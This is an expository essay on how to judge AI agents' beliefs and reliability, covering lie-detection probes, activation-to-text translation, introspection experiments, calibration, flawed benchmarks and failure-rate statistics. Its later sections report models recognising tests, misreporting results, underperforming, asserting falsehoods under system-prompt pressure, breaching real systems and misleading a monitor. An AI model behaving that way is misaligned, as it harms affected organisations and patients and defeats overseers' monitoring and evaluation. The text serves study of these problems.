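Many philosophers and decision theorists hold that a system's beliefs are whatever makes the best sense of its choices, so they would not look inside the network to find them. Someone who would rather get a dollar if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely, and we can infer this without examining their brain. By the same standard, an agent that lowers a patient's dose, orders another blood test and calls a kidney specialist believes that the patient's kidneys are failing, however it stores that information. People successfully explained each other's actions by beliefs and desires long before anyone could observe a living brain.

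Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a belief doesn't always require an internal representation, but they reply that the evidence available for language models differs from the evidence available for people. A language model can't collect its winnings from a bet and may not care about money, and in 2024 it did little except produce text. But researchers can read and alter all its activations and restart it from the same state as often as they like, which they can't do with a person.

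The first half of this reply is much weaker now that language models carry out long tasks as agents. Smolin and Wilder could also predict most of the leading models' answers about a case from a single inferred degree of belief. If a hospital only wants to predict what an agent will do with familiar patients, observing the agent's behaviour may be enough.

The same choice can have different causes. An AI agent may order a full dose of a drug because it takes the patient's kidneys to be healthy, or because it copied the dose from an example without considering the kidneys. Correcting that assumption about the kidneys would help only in the first case. Further behavioural tests can tell the two cases apart if someone thinks of the right ones. Altering the network's activations is a separate check, and it is most useful when a system might say something it doesn't believe.

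### Lie detectors in 2026

To test a lie detector properly, researchers need models that believe the opposite of what they say. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and used the models' written reasoning to confirm those beliefs. Cooney then compared two activation probes, a detector based on token probabilities, and an AI judge that read the written reasoning.

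When prompts gave 31 open models instructions or reasons to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the models with hidden beliefs, the two probes and the detector based on token probabilities did much worse. Only the judge still did well, with an average accuracy of 82% across lies and honest answers. Part of its success came from how Cooney selected the models, using a check that favoured beliefs that show up in written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

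Role-play raises the same problem as the consistent novel, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist says things that are true for the character but false in the world. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing such characters. Many probes failed, especially when they had to separate right from wrong answers given by the same character. A probe that only detects role-play can look successful when the false answers come from a character and the true ones don't, but it can't rely on that difference when all the answers come from one character.

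### Translating activations into text

A probe answers only the question its makers trained it on. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation oracles* are language models that learn to answer questions about another model's activations from examples with known answers. *Natural language autoencoders* don't need such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Their measure of success is

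1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²)/(average of |*h* − *h̄*|²),

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation and *h̄* is the average one. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Both copies first practise on summaries of ordinary text, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4 and helps to keep the texts readable. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Nothing in the formula rewards a text for being true.

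The translations can still reveal things that a model doesn't write. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude Opus 4.6 used it, answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The translations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied on its own figure, and a separate method of tracing the computation gave the same result. The model was right in this case, but an agent that ignored a surprising blood test result without saying so could endanger a patient.

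Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the model used what the translation described. They asked the model for an odd number but included a note in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They took the translation of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The model became much more likely to give an odd number. The edit changed what the model would gain from an even number and contained no instruction to write an odd one, so this is fairly good evidence that the translation had captured something the model used. In a similar experiment with a rhyme, the edits worked only about half the time.

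The translations do worse on accuracy and coherence. They often contain false claims about the text the model is reading. For example, a translation for a passage on Korean historical records included the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several words are more reliable than those that don't. Translations can also contain contradictions, and rewriting them to remove the contradictions made the rebuilt activations considerably worse.

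Anyone can check a claim about the passage by reading it, but no one can check a claim about what the model believes that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked indirectly whether the tool detects a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The translations mentioned tests more often when the model was being tested, and less often after the researchers made the test more realistic. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. A translation can therefore suggest that a model believes it is being tested when it only has the topic of tests in mind.

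Researchers are developing better checks. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) separately measures how much a translation helps to predict and how many of its claims the original text supports. Oracles also give no indication of how sure they are, a problem Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) address in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. They trained models to hide a secret word and asked four oracles to find it. When the possible words could be listed in advance, having the oracle score each one gave more right answers and confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method. A hospital could list the possible states of a patient's kidneys in the same way. But to check the scores, it would need cases where it already knew what the agent believed, and a belief is much harder to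 verify than a secret word planted by researchers.

Such tools are becoming more necessary because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which threatens the one kind of detector that held up in Cooney's tests. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely towards building tools that can help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already bases some working monitors on translated activations, but in December 2026 the team judged these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. On a ward, if a translation mentioned healthy kidneys when the patient's kidneys were failing, that could be a good reason for a pharmacist to look at the order,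 but a translation that mentioned nothing wrong would not justify letting an order through unread.

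## Can language models report their own internal states?

A pharmacist could ask an agent why it chose a dose instead of having someone read its activations. If its answers were reliable, she could approve a dose based on a recent blood test and stop one that the agent had copied from an example. She could also ask whether it was guessing, or whether something in its instructions had pushed it towards a particular drug.

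But the agent's explanations can be mostly accurate and still useless for finding out how it chose a particular dose. Suppose it bases 95% of its doses on the blood result and copies the other 5% from a worked example in its instructions. If it always says it used the blood result, it is right 95% of the time but never reveals a copied dose. It may have learned from medical texts that doctors base such doses on blood results, and so give that explanation however it chose the dose.

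### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey, sets four criteria that a self-report must meet to count as introspective.

The first is accuracy, meaning the description is true. Grounding means the description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may say so only because it was trained to. The agent that always names the blood result also lacks grounding.

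Internality means that the state affects the report without going through text the model has already written. A model could infer from its own strange replies that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules, but reporting this wouldn't meet the criterion, because anyone reading the conversation could infer it too.

The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register something about its state before describing it. Suppose researchers stimulate the part of a network that produces the word "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because the stimulation has made that the most likely next word. The report is accurate and grounded, and no earlier text revealed the answer, but the model could have produced it without recognising anything about its own state. Asking whether it notices an unexpected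 thought is a better test, because the stimulated word is not the answer to that question. Lindsey concedes that this is only indirect evidence.

### Injecting a concept

To check a self-report, researchers need to know what state the model was really in. In *concept injection*, they create that state themselves.

They first record the model's activations just before it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference, *v*, roughly represents the concept of bread. They then tell the model that they may inject a "thought" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about. As the model processes the question and answers it, they add *v* to its activations *h* at one layer:

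*h* → *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength. In control trials they add nothing. The prompt is the same either way, so it doesn't reveal whether there was an injection. The model succeeds if it reports a thought, names the right concept, and makes the report before the concept appears in its answer.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. It raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. The injections didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. The model usually missed weak injections, while strong ones took over its answer. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", it denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

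These rates would make a "no" nearly worthless. Suppose a model says yes in 20% of altered runs and never in normal ones, and half of all runs are altered. After a "no", the chance that the run was altered is still 44%. A "yes" is better evidence, but 100 control trials can't show that false alarms never happen. If the model's false-alarm rate were actually 3%, it would still get through all 100 without a false alarm about one time in twenty. At that rate, if one run in a hundred were altered, only 6% of the model's "yes" answers would be right.

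Success also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Nobody on a hospital ward would know what to tell the agent to look for.

Another experiment tested whether models can report if an output was intended. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say it and gave a reason. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, which meets the grounding criterion, but the reason it gave was invented.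 A pharmacist who asked an agent whether it had meant to order a drug could likewise get a partly grounded answer with an invented explanation.

### Predicting and explaining one's own choices

Other researchers ask whether a model has better information about itself than an observer does. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate. Van Duijn and colleagues say this suggests *privileged access*, meaning that a model can obtain information about itself better than an observer could from its inputs and outputs.

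The model may have succeeded by working out what it would answer and describing that. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that such self-simulation involves privileged access, but point out that it doesn't require the model to represent any of its own states. A hospital could get the same information by running the agent on the hypothetical patient. Song and colleagues found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model has no further advantage in predicting itself. Van Duijn and colleagues call the overall evidence mixed.

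Plunkett and colleagues tested something that a model can't read off from a single simulated answer. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional people, for example between two flats that differed in five attributes. Each person valued an option at

*U* = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*₅*x*₅,

where each *x* is an attribute on a scale from 0 to 1 and each *p* is a random weight between −100 and 100. The training examples showed which options people chose but never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

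The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that best explained the models' choices. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choices the training hadn't covered. The original models' guesses were almost unrelated to the weights, so general knowledge about people's preferences doesn't explain these correlations.

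With a correlation of 0.5, the reports account for 25% of the variation in the weights, and with 0.75, they account for 56%. Reports this accurate might show that an agent generally gives too much weight to a drug's price, but not why it chose a particular patient's dose. As Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, the models may also have stored facts about their preferences during training and recalled them without monitoring any decision. A hospital could instead estimate the weights from the agent's choices, which is how the researchers checked the reports.

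### More than noticing something odd?

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about its own representations.

Singh and colleagues found that some apparent successes don't require privileged access. In one earlier experiment, researchers computed a number from a model's activations for each of many sentences about everyday actions, and used it to label the sentences "high" or "low". After seeing some labelled examples, the model labelled new sentences well, apparently by reading its own activations. But simple classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained on the network's initial encoding of the words, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the models. When the labels no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than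 they would have by always giving the more common label. Similarly, an agent that seemed to report its internal estimate of a patient's kidney function might just be rereading the blood result.

Detecting an injected concept requires privileged access, because the prompt is the same with or without the injection. But injection also makes the activations unusual, so a model may detect only that something is odd. To distinguish detecting altered activations from detecting anything unusual, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept.

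When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 11% of trials with altered activations, 49% of those with the strange prompt, and none of the normal ones. This alone is weak evidence that the model confused altered activations with a strange prompt, since "injection" may have been the closer of two poor descriptions of the prompt. But models also failed to distinguish them when "prompt manipulation" was a possible answer. In one version, Llama 3.1 70B attributed altered activations to an injection in 40% of trials and to the prompt in 38%.

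A model could pass this test without performing second-order computation. Using earlier activations is not enough, because every layer of a network does that. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. A model with this rule could report alterations reliably without representing the activations as its own. To rule this out, researchers could test the model with large, unaltered activations and with alterations that leave the size unchanged. Evidence of self-monitoring would be stronger if the same internal signal responded to several kinds of disturbance and also made the model more cautious.

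Defenders of a functional definition can reply that they never claimed this much, and Singh and colleagues agree that the studies they examined define introspection by what it does. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that noticing an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, not a rival explanation. They count a report as introspective if it depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on text the model has written, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words.

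A functional definition is enough for many practical purposes, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though it has no concept of smoke. But an agent that can report only that something is odd can't tell a pharmacist whether the cause is a misleading instruction, an unusual patient or a fault in the network, and each calls for a different response.

### Tracing the report through the network

Studies of open models suggest that detecting an injected concept and naming it are separate processes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that when Qwen3 235B detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection to features that respond to an injection and suppress the model's default answer of "no". When they removed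 the activation pattern behind Gemma 3 27B's refusals, detection rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. Ordinary training may therefore hide some of a model's ability to report injections.

In September 2026, Zou and colleagues published a stricter test. Models saw ten labelled words and had to say which word's activations the researchers had altered, or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of each answer, so the models couldn't take hints from what they had already written. The table compares the results with those of earlier tests, using the best layer for each of the larger models.

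| Model | Task | Success in altered runs | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Detect and name a concept | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | Detect an injection | 54% | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3 235B | Detect and name a concept | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Locate a change among ten words | 66% | 12% |
| Qwen3 4B | Locate a change among ten words | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Locate a change among ten words | 44% | 37% |

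Zou and colleagues traced these answers to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In each model, 32 "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which word it named. The researchers then gave the gate heads the values from a change at one word and the router heads the values from a change at a different word. The models named the word from the router heads about 40% of the time and the word from the gate heads less than 5% of the time. Resetting the gate heads to normal made the models answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the location of the change. A model can therefore hold information about a change without reporting it.

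Random alterations of the same size produced hardly any correct answers, which Zou and colleagues see as evidence against a general anomaly detector. But they had tuned the layer and strength and kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the results may not extend to other disturbances.

Other studies show how much the conditions matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters could report whether their computation had changed. Their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, no better than chance, although probes detected the changes with 75% to 96% accuracy in the two models for which the strength of the changes was calibrated. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OLMo 3 32B could identify which of nine sentences had been altered. The model was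 right 90% of the time when the change was at the first layer, but only 38% of the time when it was at the seventh. Even in a network with random weights, a probe could locate the sentence 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Finding an alteration may therefore be much easier than reporting the reasons for a decision.

A state can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave a model an artificial "pain" state that changed its behaviour. They could detect the state where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it. Without that training, the model almost never reported the state more often than it did in control runs.

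In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment with fictional people's preferences on Qwen3 32B and tracked the model's choices and its reports about them during training. At one point, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report. Two versions of an agent can therefore make similarly good decisions but differ greatly in how well they explain them, so a hospital would have to retest the explanations after every update.

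Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of accurate reporting inside the network. They estimated how much each part of a small set of added weights contributed to the model's choices and to its reports, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity averaged 0.34 for 32 accurate reporters and 0.08 for 32 inaccurate ones. This test doesn't require anyone to understand the reports, but the two groups' scores overlap. If the scores in each group followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would outscore a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time, which is too weak to certify an individual model.

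### Using self-reports and confidence

An agent's self-report, like a translation of its activations, can be a good reason to check a decision, but it does not yet justify skipping a check. If the agent reports that an example in its instructions influenced a dose, a pharmacist can quickly look at the example.

A hospital can also test an explanation without access to the activations. If the agent names the blood result as its reason, the hospital can change that result in a copy of the record and run the agent several times to see whether the dose changes. It can then restore the result and remove the worked example. If the dose depends on the example and not on the blood result, the explanation was false. These tests show whether the stated reason affects the decision, but not whether the agent identified it through introspection.

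An agent can report useful confidence without introspection. Suppose it is right for 95% of ordinary patients and 70% of transplant patients. If it reads "transplant" in the record and reports 70% confidence, that figure is calibrated and helps a doctor decide which cases to take over, even though anyone with the same record and past results could have calculated it. Hathidara's formula for predicting an agent's success likewise used only the number of steps and the length of the output. Conversely, an agent could correctly report that it had relied on yesterday's blood test and still be far too confident in the dose.

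A model's confidence can carry information that its direct answer lacks. In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer when asked whether its computation had changed, but it was less confident in that answer when it had. Its confidence separated altered from normal runs with an AUROC of 0.65. A hospital could use such a signal without settling whether the model was introspecting, if the signal proved reliable on the hospital's own cases.

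## Why can a system test well and still fail in use?

An agent's confidence can be reliable when tested on a hospital's own cases and unreliable a few months later, even if nobody has changed the agent. The patients may have changed, the test may have measured something other than what was intended, or the agent may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### A change in the mix of cases

Forecaster A, from the earlier example, always gives 70% confidence. The system is right in 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, so A is calibrated as long as half the cases are easy. Now suppose that a neighbouring hospital closes its kidney unit and hard cases rise to 80% of the total. The system is right in

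0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

of cases. It has not become worse at either kind, but A is now overconfident by 12 points. Statisticians call a difference between the cases in a test and the cases in use *distribution shift*.

If a wrong action loses twice as much as a right one gains, acting is worthwhile only above 67% confidence. A user who relies on forecaster A acts on every case, so the total payoff from 100 cases falls from +10 to −26. Forecaster B, which gives 90% for easy cases and 50% for hard ones, stays calibrated. Its user acts only on the easy cases and still gains, though the total falls from +35 to +14 because there are fewer easy cases.

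B is safe only while the success rate for each kind of case stays the same. If bacteria become resistant to the usual drug, the system's success rate on easy cases might fall from 90% to 70%, and B would be overconfident too. A hospital can notice a change in the mix by counting easy and hard cases as they arrive, but it needs recent outcomes from the ward, broken down by kind of case, to notice a fall in the success rate.

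### Uneven ability

Counting hard cases requires knowing which cases are hard for the system. This is difficult with language models, which can do one task well and fail at another that looks nearly the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

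Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The supports are questions the model can answer, and the spans are the gaps it has to fill in, which it does less reliably the longer they are. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can accept an average of 6 metres while crossing would wrongly trust this bridge based on the 5-metre average.

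In the formal model, using an answer is worth

1 − σ²/*q*,

where σ² is the expected squared error for that question and *q* is smaller when errors matter more. Not using it is worth 0. The average of σ² over a span is a sixth of the span's length. With *q* = 1, someone who uses every answer gets 1 − 6.8/6, or −0.13 per question. Someone who can tell which span a question falls on uses the answers only on short spans, where each is worth 0.67. Those are a fifth of the questions, so the average over all questions is +0.13. With the signal, the same AI becomes worth using.

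Doubling the number of supports halves every span and raises the value of using every answer to +0.43. But if the user then moves to decisions where errors matter twice as much, the value drops back to −0.13. So people still need a local signal if they respond to a better model by using it for more serious decisions.

The bridge is a theoretical model, and its average misleads only when a test gives every span equal weight. A test that randomly samples users' real questions would get the average right but wouldn't show where the long spans are. To find them, a hospital could make small changes to real cases, such as changing the units of a blood result, and check whether the agent's confidence falls wherever its accuracy does.

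### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test can give consistent scores that graders agree on without measuring the skill it is named after. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten popular tests for agents that found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one test, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. An agent that scored 60% on 100 such tasks might have passed 38 by doing nothing and solved only 22 of the 62 that required action, or 35%.

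Many tests also use a language model to play the customer. In a study that Caban describes, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with tests using real people, the simulations underestimated agents' success on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Agents also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that an average over all customers would hide.

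Caban argues that the effects of such flaws multiply. If task design preserves 70% of what a test should measure, simulation 80% and grading 75%, the final score preserves at most 42%. Caban calls this a rough guide, not a theorem, and nobody could measure the share lost in grading for any of the tests Caban examined. But the basic point doesn't depend on the percentages, because careful grading can't fix a task that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

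An easy way to check a test is to run a trivial program on it, such as one that orders the standard dose for everybody. If the program scores well, the test is a poor measure of how well a system judges doses. Finding that agents with higher scores went on to place better orders for real patients would be better evidence that the test measures this skill.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it thought they were testing it and would prefer them to be honest about it. OpenAI uses the broader term *metagaming* for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the situation the model has been given.

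Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports how often the model mentioned a grader during reinforcement learning. Early in training, it mentioned one in most of the long coding tasks, even though their instructions didn't. By the end of training, it did so in about 5% of exercises on honesty, harmlessness and related behaviour.

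A model may also recognise a test without writing this down. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, on a simulated conversation in which a user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model handled the user well and nobody mentioned grading, but one translation described "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". This doesn't show how common silent recognition is, since translations can be wrong and Anthropic mostly chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, from an early version of the model.

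An agent's ability to recognise tests matters if it changes how the agent behaves. Suppose an agent would act recklessly in 2% of real cases, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would then see reckless behaviour in only 0.2% of tests. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would measure the 0.2% more precisely, but would not bring the estimate closer to 2%.

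Anthropic describes cases in which the model seemed to regard its surroundings as fake and took a forbidden action, so a test may also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model could deliberately underperform, which would make it look less capable than it is.

In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in one setting does not establish reliability in others. More realistic tests help. In a simulation OpenAI based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's use, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

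Experience in real use helps too. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed and largely agreed with Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage. But it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. A few weeks without major incidents are weaker evidence about how a system will handle emergencies that arise once a year. Before delegating decisions to an agent, a hospital could have it propose orders for real patients while doctors keep deciding, so that the records contain nothing artificial that the agent could recognise as a test.

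### Honesty under pressure

A model can also give a false answer because its instructions push it to, even when it would otherwise answer correctly. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test called MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure from a user or the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions). Mythos 5.1 remained consistent with its stated belief in about 85% of cases, compared with 91% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Opus 5.

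Anthropic traces the decline to system prompts that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. The model wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false but complied anyway, partly because it classified the claim as "low-harm". Writing a conspiracy theory on request is very different from deceiving a doctor, but the same model would also be classifying harm on a hospital ward, and it could get that wrong.

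This weakness doesn't extend to every kind of honesty. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished a task. But in one coding session, an early version reported that a strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it hadn't run any tests. Translations of its activations suggested that it represented the result as invented.

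Suppose a hospital tests an agent's confidence with neutral instructions, then deploys it with an instruction to reassure anxious families. The test results may no longer apply, even though the agent's model of each patient's condition is unchanged. The hospital should repeat the test with the exact instructions it plans to use. If the agent then reports a better outlook for the same patients, the instruction is distorting its answers.

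### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

A wrong belief about its own situation can lead a capable agent to do serious harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic added a fourth incident and a detailed analysis in September.

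During one run, Claude Mythos 5 kept calling the real internet a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each result it had received, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but the model had clearly said so for only 1% during the run.

That gap overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, whereas the 1% counts only unprompted remarks. The copies also hadn't seen the statement that there was no internet access, which was a sensible reason to expect a simulation. The model's answers over time are stronger evidence. Anthropic went back to many points in the recorded run and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, the figure was about 15%, and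 for a long stretch it was close to zero, although signs of a real system kept appearing.

At one point the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. By the threshold rule, a 95% chance of being in a simulation justifies going ahead only if the harm to a real target would be less than 19 times the benefit of finishing the exercise. When the questioner asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real to 2% or less, without any new evidence.

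A more accurate belief did not make the model stop either. When Anthropic reran one decision with clearer signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before.

| Model | What it said about its situation | What reliably stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was a simulation | An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet |
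| An internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica | A statement, inserted into its own reasoning, that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | A note from the operator prohibiting access |

Even after the statement that stopped its original plan, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of runs. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but wrongly believed it had permission to act. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate at which Opus 4.7 acted against the company from 69% to 23%. A hospital therefore has to find out which of an agent's beliefs is wrong. An agent that thinks the ward is an exercise needs different information from one that knows the patients are real but thinks it may change anyone's orders.

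Anthropic suspects that training contributed to the mistake. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. Suppose 999 in 1,000 of the environments it has met were simulated, and it now sees evidence that is 100 times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one. If it starts from that experience, it should still put the chance that its surroundings are real at only about 9%. This is distribution shift in the self model, because a starting assumption that was accurate in training is badly wrong in use.

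In July, Anthropic explained the incidents by saying the models believed their targets were part of the simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. Translations of Mythos 5's activations contained hints of unspoken doubts, but Anthropic considers that evidence inconclusive.

The model's account also misled an AI monitor. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't see Mythos 5's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. With the internal research model, however, the monitor noticed the harm only because it read about it in the reasoning. A hospital that uses such a monitor should run it both with and without access to the model's reasoning.

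Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem because none of them gave a model both mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real and a task with no permitted solution. In a new test that did, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The models did this only when they expressed a belief that the situation was at least partly fake. They were right in this test, so the results don't show what the newer models would do if they were wrong.

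The safest agent would avoid irreversible harm whether or not it thought its surroundings were real. To test for this, a hospital could label a case as a training exercise, include signs that the patient is real, and connect the agent to a copy of the ordering system whose orders can't reach any patient. If the agent stops to ask before placing a dangerous order, the hospital has some reason to trust it when it misjudges its situation.

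## How much evidence does a high-stakes decision need?

An agent that stops to ask in one staged case may not do so in the next thousand. The number of cases a hospital needs to see depends on how much harm a wrong action does. Suppose a wrong order does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good. Under the threshold rule, the agent should act only if its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 1,001.

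### Trials without a failure

If an agent gets a share *p* of its orders wrong, and its errors are independent of each other, the chance that it gets *n* orders in a row right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To bring the limit below 1 in 1,001, the hospital needs about 3,000 trials without an error. If it sees one error, it needs about 4,750 trials in all.

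| Harm of a wrong act, as a multiple of the gain from a right one | Error must stay below | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 5 | 14 | 22 |
| 99 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

This test rejects many good agents. An agent that errs half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. The test also passes some bad agents. If 20 vendors each offer an agent that errs slightly more often than the limit allows, on average one agent will pass, and a hospital that buys whichever agent passed will get one that errs too often.

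The trials also have to resemble the cases the agent will handle. If 2% of patients have failing kidneys, 3,000 trials include only about 60 of them, and 60 trials without an error can only rule out error rates above about 5% for that group. To lower that limit to about 0.1%, the hospital would need 150,000 ordinary trials, or 3,000 chosen from that group, without an error in the group. Ten orders for the same patient are also not ten independent trials, because one misreading of the record can make all ten wrong.

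### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A widely quoted requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of *t* hours without one is e^(−λ*t*), which falls to 5% when *t* is about 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours would therefore take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one system, or 342 years for a thousand systems running in parallel.

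*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement ten times stricter, that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. If a system only just met this requirement, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

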